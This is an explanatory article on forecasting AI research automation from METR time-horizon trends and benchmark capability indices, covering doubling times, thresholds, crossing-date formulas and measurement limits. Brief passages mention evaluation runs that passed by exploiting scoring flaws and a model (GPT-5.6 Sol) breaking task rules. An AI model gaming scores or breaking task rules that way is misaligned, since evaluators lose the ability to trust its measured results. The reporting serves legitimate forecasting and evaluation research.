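# Extrapolating AI capability trends to forecast when AI research will be automated

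## From a capability trend to a predicted date

Extrapolating capability trends is a way to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do something they cannot do yet. The forecaster measures successive systems on one scale, estimates how fast the scores grow, and projects that growth forward to the level of interest. One use of the method is to predict when AI research will be automated, meaning that AI systems do most of the designing, coding and experimenting that produces the next AI systems. Such systems could speed up the development of their own successors. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees disagreed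 about when it would happen.

A test shows what a finished system can do, so the capability already exists by the time the result arrives. That is too late for a company or government that needs a year to prepare. Extrapolating the trend in earlier test results gives a date in advance, but the date may be wrong.

Most test scores are hard to extrapolate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon score close to full marks on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Progress on one skill also doesn't predict progress on another. In 2013, someone might have used past speech-recognition scores to guess the scores of 2015, but not to foresee the jump in reading comprehension after 2016.

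A dated forecast therefore needs a series of measurements on a single scale, a growth rate, and a threshold on that scale at which the forecaster will count AI research as automated. Forecasters can estimate the growth rate and get some idea of its error from the measurements, but they have to judge for themselves how capable a system must be to take over AI research. Those who agree on every data point can still differ by years because they choose different thresholds.

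### The time horizon

The most widely used scale comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating systems by the length of the tasks they can do. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The success rate is 50% unless 80% is stated.

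In one of METR's tasks, the solver writes a short program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. A skilled human takes 56 minutes. An AI system with a time horizon of 56 minutes should succeed at about half of the tasks of that length. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against human time over a large collection of tasks. The success rate on an individual task can be far from half. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

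The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI system runs. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people used for comparison are competent professionals with no background on the project, such as new hires or freelancers. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score automatically. An AI system with an eight-hour horizon on such tasks is therefore well short of being able to do a day's work in somebody's job.

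The doubling time is how long the longest measured time horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The trend line through the models in between implies that the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers all the horizons together.

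Later estimates show faster growth. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), with a new task collection. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the collection includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the update, which gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

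### Thresholds and required horizons

A threshold is a stated level of research automation whose crossing date somebody forecasts. Forecasters use several, and they are far from equivalent:

- One-month horizon: an AI system completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled human a work month, or 167 hours.
- Automated coder: an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defined this milestone.
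- Near-full automation of AI research: AI systems do almost all of the work of AI research and development. One METR researcher has published a model for dating it, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model.
- Doubled pace of progress: AI speeds up a company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The AI company Anthropic has set itself this line, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript.

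Of these, only the one-month horizon is already on METR's scale. To use a trend in time horizons to predict when the automated coder will arrive, a forecaster must first decide how long an AI's horizon must be before an AI company would prefer it to its engineers. This is the required horizon, the time horizon that a forecaster assumes a system must reach for the threshold to count as crossed.

Forecasters have no agreed way to choose the required horizon. In four of the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants tracked progress towards automated research by task length, from the one- or two-hour software tasks of 2025 to research projects of 40 hours or more. A forecaster who required a 40-hour horizon would have to conclude that AI has already reached the threshold, because Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, can handle tasks of about one human work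 week. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own research, describes humans as still central to AI development. METR's update also suggests that humans are still needed. When METR had models design new evaluations, a routine part of its own research, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Someone who thinks AI research depends on the judgement needed for such design work will set the required horizon very high, or will doubt that any horizon on automatically scored tasks is enough.

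Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. METR (2026) calls speculation about horizons of months or years fraught. METR's tasks are all self-contained, but most human work that takes months requires collaboration. Different reasonable ways of extending the task collection could also produce quite different trends. So although a horizon of one work year is a definite number of hours, it is unclear what an AI with that horizon could do in practice.

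A doubled pace of progress is a special case because an investigator can look for it directly in a company's records, as METR did at Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the evidence as showing that the company has already crossed this threshold. If she is right, there is no date left to forecast. But the range includes values well short of a doubling, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders cannot check how much of the gain came from AI. Even an observable threshold may therefore be hard to date after the fact.

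### The crossing-date formula

Suppose the best time horizon today is *h* and it doubles every *D* months. After *t* months it will be *h* × 2^(*t*/*D*). To find when it reaches a required horizon *H*, set the two equal and solve for *t*, which gives *t* = *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*). In words:

crossing date = date of last measurement + doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from the current horizon to the required one. The date of the last measurement is the measured model's public release date, following METR's convention.

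Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Extrapolating from o3 gives a date within that range. A work month of 167 hours is 91 times o3's 110-minute horizon, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, these doublings would take about 1,350 days from o3's release in April 2025, ending in December 2028.

GPT-6 Astra gives a later starting point. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The model's "work week" converts to about 40 hours. That figure is rounded and secondhand, but Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, reached a similar one by another method. He used Anthropic's internal index of model capability to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

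The table assumes a current horizon of 40 hours and a work year of 2,000 hours. It applies both the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the long-run doubling time of seven months. The results illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.06 | 7 months: April 2027 | 14 months: November 2027 |
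| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months: May 2028 | 40 months: December 2029 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months: May 2029 | 63 months: November 2031 |

The months in the table start at the model's release, but nobody could have acted on the calculation that early. Lead time, the interval between a warning and the crossing of the threshold, starts when the warning is issued. METR published its update eleven weeks after Astra's release. A warning issued with the update would have come about five months before the one-month horizon was crossed at the fast rate, and about twelve months before at the slow rate. A delay matters more when growth is faster, because eleven weeks is about a third of the doubling time at the long-run rate and about 0.7 of it at the recent rate.

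### How errors in the inputs move the date

If the required horizon is wrong by some factor, the crossing date moves by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of that factor. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which moves the date by 12 months at the fast rate and 23 months at the slow one. This shift doesn't depend on how far away the threshold is, so for a near threshold it can exceed the entire time until the predicted crossing. At the fast rate, the crossing date for 167 hours is April 2027. If the right figure were 1,670 hours, the date would be April 2028, and if it were 16.7 hours, the date would be April 2026, months before Astra came out.

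Errors of that size are easy to make. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a 50% time horizon of a few hours on the company's own work, a tenth or less of the 40 hours on METR's collection. The two horizons are not strictly comparable, because different people estimated the task lengths for different purposes. Still, to predict when a system could do 167-hour projects inside OpenAI, a forecaster might have to set the threshold at well over 1,000 hours on METR's scale.

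If growth is steadily exponential, even large gaps of this kind delay the predicted date by only a few years. Naam, who argues that the charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research, calculates that a hundredfold gap amounts to only seven doublings, or about two years at the fast rate and four at the slow one. Kwa and colleagues made a similar point about their own projection: if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to AI agents that complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Both calculations assume that horizons double as quickly on real work as on the benchmark. Naam argues that they don't. If he is right, the gap widens over time, and adding a fixed number of months to the forecast will not correct for it.

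The current horizon is uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few tasks hard enough to set an upper limit on its ability. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, starting from 5 hours instead of 12 makes any crossing date four or five months later, and starting from 66 hours makes it nine months earlier.

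The choice of success rate affects the predicted date in the same way. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but doubled at nearly the same pace. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% at a given task length therefore delays the predicted date by 2 to 2.6 doublings, or seven to nine months at the fast rate.

The effect of an error in the doubling time, by contrast, grows with the distance to the threshold. Each extra month of doubling time delays the work-month horizon by two months and the work-year horizon by nearly six. Using the slow rate instead of the fast one delays them by seven and 19 months, respectively. The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If growth is superexponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, the trend crosses each threshold earlier than the formula predicts, and the difference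 is largest for the most distant thresholds.

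## Task time horizons: how they are measured and projected

METR estimates the current horizon and the doubling time in the crossing-date formula in two steps. It first estimates each AI system's horizon from the tasks the system passes and fails. It then fits a straight line to the horizons of successive systems, on a logarithmic scale, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. The procedure has stayed much the same since 2025, but METR has changed the tasks twice, in January and November 2026.

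### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks from three sets. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), supplied 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning engineering, each eight hours long. The other 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds.

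One SWAA task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and repairing the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. Kwa and colleagues added the very short tasks so they could measure old models. GPT-2 has a horizon of two seconds, so with only tasks of a minute or longer they could not have measured it or extended the trend back to 2019.

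METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long rather than two and a half, so a single very slow worker has less influence. Failed attempts don't count, although nearly half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed (272 of 558). For 21 of the HCAST tasks, researchers estimated the length themselves.

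A measured time horizon depends a great deal on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real changes to METR's own code, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make them as the code's maintainers. AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A horizon of 40 hours therefore means 40 hours of a newcomer's time. If the same ratios held for AI research, which nobody has shown, that would correspond to between two and eight hours for an insider. This range is compatible with the horizon of a few hours that OpenAI's figures suggest for its own research tasks.

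METR then runs AI models on the tasks. Each model needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small development set of tasks, so that the model doesn't fail for trivial reasons, before moving to the main collection. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task. METR now does six runs per task and limits the time and the amount of text the model can process. Reviewers check for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

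Every run ends up as a success or a failure. Where a task yields a score on a continuous scale, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. For RE-Bench this is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. METR then fits a logistic curve for each system, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at every task length:

p(success) = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

In this equation, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the difference of the logarithms is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so *h* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Fitting the curve means finding the *h* and *β* that best match the observed successes and failures. Similar tasks each get less weight, so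 a family of nine counts three times as much as a single task instead of nine times.

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. σ(*x*) reaches 0.8 when *x* is ln 4, about 1.39, so with natural logarithms the 80% horizon is

*h*₈₀ = *h* × e^(−1.39/*β*)

A flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart. In the 2025 data the 80% horizon was roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. Extending that curve to shorter tasks gives a 95% horizon about 30 times shorter than the 50% one, and a 99% horizon about 200 times shorter. For o3, whose 50% horizon was 110 minutes, this would mean less than four minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't report such figures, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. But the calculation gives a rough idea of how much shorter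 a system's tasks would have to be when failures have serious consequences.

The approach requires human time to be a reasonable guide to how hard a task is for AI, and on average it is. Across the 2025 tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a blog post about the research, suggests a reason: AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any one step. The fit is visibly off at around one minute, where success rates jump between the SWAA tasks and the HCAST tasks. Item response theory, the standard method for scoring human tests, would avoid this problem by estimating each task's difficulty from the AI results, but the scale would no longer be in hours and couldn't be compared with a work week or a work month.

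### The line through the horizons

For the second step, Kwa and colleagues used ordinary linear regression on the models that were at the frontier when they came out:

log *h* = *a* + *b* × release date

The slope *b* is the daily growth in the logarithm of the horizon, so the doubling time in days is log 2 divided by *b*. The interval of 166 to 240 days around the estimate of 207 days comes from redrawing the data 10,000 times, sampling at random first among the task families, then among the tasks in each family, then among the runs on each task. The interval accounts for chance in the selection of tasks and runs, but not for a change in the growth rate after the last model in the data or the possibility that horizons on real research work grow at a different rate.

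The paper first came out in March 2025 as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and a later version covers 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 to the newly added o3. That version projects a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, which looks wide given the trend's narrow interval. Extrapolating from o3 with the ends of that interval gives April 2028 and July 2029. The projected range is wider partly because o3 lies well above the trend line, so a projection along the line starts from a lower horizon and reaches the one-month horizon later.

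Kwa and colleagues found that the slope changed little when they varied the weights of the tasks, the type of regression or the regularisation (a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme). The slope also didn't depend much on the very short SWAA tasks, since the trend from 2023 to 2025 without them was only about 20% faster than the full trend from 2019. They also scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace.

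Kwa and colleagues also checked the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from large open-source projects, with estimates of how long each one takes. The doubling time was about 70 days, against 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the time estimates, which are for someone who already knows the code, explain the difference. If such estimates are too short for the easy problems in particular, older models' horizons will be too low and growth since then will look too fast. Growth was exponential on both sets of tasks, but the rate differed by a factor of two, a much larger error than any interval in the paper would suggest.

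METR also considered other curve shapes. A straight line without the logarithm fitted the 2019–2025 data much worse, and so did a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a finite date. A curve that levels off is harder to rule out. METR rejects it because the data show no slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast with such a curve, but it doesn't show whether growth will level off.

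The failed runs give some idea of how the models improved. Of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from November 2023, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. For OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, this caused two of 32 failures. o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, though the comparison is uneven because o1 failed at harder tasks.

### Time Horizon 1.1 and the choice of window

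In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different evaluation software, which had little effect. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes under the old software and 57 under the new.

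On the new collection, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the 196-day figure relies partly on the horizons it had measured for them earlier.

To show how much the choice of rate matters, the table applies each rate to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR estimated its horizon at 320 minutes, the longest in the January data.

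| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | One work month (167 hours) | One work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 | December 2027 |

Every row uses the same starting model and thresholds. The work month is five doublings away from Opus 4.5, so each extra day of doubling time delays the projected date by five days. The slowest and fastest doubling times differ by 107 days, which puts their projected dates for the work month almost a year and a half apart. For the work year, the gap is two and a half years.

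A single line drawn through a series that bends upwards is too steep for the early years and too shallow for the late ones, so choosing which years to fit means judging why growth sped up. If something lasting changed around 2024, such as how companies train their models, the older models pull the estimate away from the current rate and the forecaster should drop them. If growth in 2024 and 2025 was only temporarily fast, the long series is the better guide to the following years. The horizons alone can't show which is right, because Time Horizon 1.1 includes only 11 models that were the best of their time, and fewer still since 2024. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day figure, while the 131-day figure has one of 107 to 161 days. Forecasters who pick the starting year after seeing where the curve bends also risk choosing the window with the most striking slope.

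The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. Since 2023, it was 165 days on the original collection and 131 days on the new one. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes on the old tasks and 3.5 minutes on the new ones. GPT-5, released 29 months later, had a time horizon of 138 minutes on the old tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones. Between the two models, the time horizon therefore doubled 4.7 times on the old tasks, or once every 6.2 months, and 5.9 times on the new tasks, or once every 4.9 months. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend.

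### The measurement ceiling

METR fits a logistic curve to estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. The fit needs failures as well as successes, so METR must have a good number of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. By early 2026 it was running out of longer ones. According to METR, most tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. When a system passes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and its position depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

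The 17 long tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1 temporarily reduced the uncertainty in the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon with the original tasks to 2.3 times with the new collection. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the upper limit was more than five times the estimate. David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee points out that the estimate was twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. The interval is too wide to tell whether this was a sharp acceleration, as it appears on a chart, or noise.

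The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons had also widened. METR's first figures for Opus 4.6, in February, were 14 and a half hours at 50% and one hour and three minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 14, compared with four to six in the 2025 paper. The newest models may be less consistent for their level, or there may have been too few long tasks to determine how steeply success falls with task length. With the new ratio, requiring 80% success adds 3.8 doublings to a forecast rather than 2 to 2.6.

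METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that on 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation used in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to about 12 hours. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, so it delays a projected date by only about a month. Regularisation had hardly mattered in 2025, when models failed at plenty of tasks, but by 2026 it could noticeably change the horizons of the latest models. The January 2026 doubling times predate the correction.

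In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. A lower bound like this can help show whether a system has passed a threshold, but it is of little use for estimating a growth rate, since the true value could be 16 hours or 60.

In June, METR (2026) found that its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model broke the rules of the task. Counting such runs as failures, counting them as successes and leaving them out each give a different horizon.

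Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing humans on them is expensive. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. If half of all attempts succeed, as in 2025, getting three successful human times for each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours each would mean paying for about 180 attempts and 7,000 hours of skilled work. That is nearly three times the human time behind the original paper. The best horizon might well have doubled again before the work was finished.

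### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced a new collection, Time Horizon 2 (TH2), which adds longer tasks. METR uses estimated human times for the longest ones, according to Newsroom America. Some are also more open-ended, and models do much worse on those that require judgement than on coding. The longer tasks let METR again estimate a horizon for the newest models, for which the old collection had given only a lower bound. Faisal, for example, reports a horizon of one work week for GPT-6 Astra.

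The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days for data since 2023 and 89 days for data since 2024. So the update supports the faster growth of recent years, but not the fastest estimate of it.

Astra's horizon is a rough test of the three January rates, none of which used any model released in 2026. Astra came out a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the 196-day rate predicts a horizon of about 15 hours for September 2026, the 131-day rate about 24 hours and the 89-day rate about 48 hours. The horizon METR reported in November, a work week of 40 hours, is closest to the last of these and well over twice what the 196-day rate from the long series predicts. However, this is only one model, and the test compares a horizon from the old tasks with a rounded figure from the new ones. If TH2's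 tasks are easier for AI than old tasks that take humans the same time, part of the apparent growth comes from the change of tasks.

An outside analysis gives some reason to trust the growth rate more than the horizons. METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although many of these times rest on a handful of attempts and some on no successful attempt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, and an AI system wrote almost all of the code for the analysis.

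The horizons moved much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. When someone gives up after ten hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than an estimate based only on successful attempts. If the tasks are longer than METR assumed, so are the horizons of the systems that pass them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a fixed required horizon, that is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent rate.

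The doubling time is robust to such errors because they affect old and new models alike, which moves the line up or down without tilting it. An error that grows with task length would tilt it. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks, which only METR could check. In that case, the long tasks would take an average professional longer than measured, so the newest models' horizons are too low and true growth is faster than measured growth. Estimated human times could also tilt the line if estimators misjudge long tasks more than short ones, and the newest horizons rest mostly on such estimates. The measured doubling time could then be too long or too short, because people often underestimate how long big projects take, but METR's estimators may know that and overcorrect.

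### Months-long projects by mid-2028

In September 2026, before METR's update, more than 20 researchers, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper that extends the recent trend to much longer work. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), they write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

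Mid-2028 seems a cautious date at first sight. Three work months are 500 hours, which is 3.6 doublings from 40 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the best 50% horizon would reach 500 hours in October 2027. Mid-2028 is 22 months after Astra's release, so the date would still hold if the doubling time lengthened to about six months.

Requiring higher reliability quickly shrinks that margin. If growth continues at the recent rate, the 50% horizon will be around 2,800 hours in mid-2028. In the 2025 data, the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon. That ratio would put the 80% horizon at three or four work months in mid-2028, which fits the researchers' date well. With the ratio of nearly 14 that METR first found for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be only about five weeks, and it would not reach three months until about December 2028. All of these dates also assume that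 a research project lasting months is about as hard for AI as an automatically scored task of the same length. METR can't check this assumption because it has no human-timed tasks anywhere near that long.

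## Benchmark scores and capability indices as a second trend

Ordinary benchmark scores are easier to obtain than time horizons, because nobody has to time people on the tasks, and researchers have them for far more models. A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long-range forecast, but a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, gives forecasters a longer series to extend.

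### Why a single benchmark extrapolates badly

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer be used to distinguish between strong models.

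Scores on such a test tend to follow an S-curve. While a model is too weak for nearly all of the problems, large improvements barely change its score. The score climbs quickly once most of the problems come within reach, and slows again when only the hardest or faulty ones remain. Suppose that the ability behind the two Tier 4 scores rose steadily along a logistic curve, the shape METR uses for success rates. The score would then have grown by about two percentage points a month at the start, 12 a month around the middle and one a month at the end. Someone who extended the starting pace would have predicted 97.6% after more than three years instead of 14 months. Someone who extended the middle pace from a score of 50% would have predicted more than 100% within five months. (Epoch changed the problems in between, so these figures illustrate the shape and don't measure it.)

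Fitting an S-curve instead of a straight line is of limited help, because early scores contain little information about when the steep part will begin. Percentage points are also hard to compare between tests. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath as a whole had risen from about 10% to 25% since the start of the year, and that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, had risen from 75% to 85%. The raw scores can't show which advance was larger.

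### Putting benchmarks on one scale

No useful test is both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for a current model. But many models in between have taken several tests, and their results show how much harder one test is than another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used these overlaps to estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Their equation underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

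score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. METR uses nearly the same equation for time horizons, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues infer a benchmark's difficulty from how well AI models do on it, so their scale isn't measured in hours.

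Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every *α* leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every *C* and *D*. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

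The public index uses larger numbers than the paper's scale. Epoch AI's published table gives the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without an uncertainty interval, which suggests that Epoch AI uses these two models to set the scale. The same two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one unit equals about 24 points.

METR now has its own index, the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to their November 2026 update. An index complements METR's time horizons because an equation like Epoch's doesn't require data on how long people take to complete tasks.

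### Growth since 2024

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An earlier Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put growth since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. The 14-point trend is based on 13 models that each set a record on release, from o1-mini at 137 points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. If the trend continued, it would reach 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for a model that sets a new record on that date. That interval spans more than eight months of growth.

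The line is drawn through record-setting models, so the best available model falls below it between records. By mid-August 2026 the line had reached 164.5, but no model had yet beaten Fable 5. On any particular day, AI capabilities can therefore be up to a couple of months behind the line.

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines joined at a break. The best fit put the break in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year (roughly eight ECI points) before the break and by 0.689 (roughly 16 points) after it, or 1.95 times as fast. This fell just short of the doubling they required to report an acceleration. In earlier tests on artificial data with no acceleration, the procedure had still reported one 38% of the time on average, so this result alone would be weak evidence.

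Epoch's model scores give some further support for a break in spring 2024 rather than in September. Its newer analysis compares reasoning models with older types, whose best score rose by only six points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The rise was about three points a year until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and about 11 a year after that, so progress seems to have sped up among models without the new reasoning training too. The early rate is rough, because the interval for GPT-4's score alone runs from 121 to 130 points.

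Ho and colleagues point out that the time horizon trend also steepened in 2024. This agreement is reassuring, but the two series are less independent than they look, because both consist largely of problems with checkable answers, and AI companies train their models heavily on such problems. If this training had raised scores on checkable problems faster than ability on other work, both trends would have steepened together.

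### From index points to hours

To use the index in the crossing-date formula, a forecaster has to convert it into a time horizon. Ho and colleagues did this by comparing their capability estimates with the horizons that Kwa and colleagues had measured. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

Capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Most single benchmarks account for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. The coding test SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons of the held-back models less accurately than guessing their average horizon for each model would have.

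Since the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to the index, steady growth in points means exponential growth in hours. A simpler version of the conversion is a rule of thumb that Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, passes on: among the models METR has measured, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The doubling time is then

doubling time in months = 12 × points per doubling / points per year

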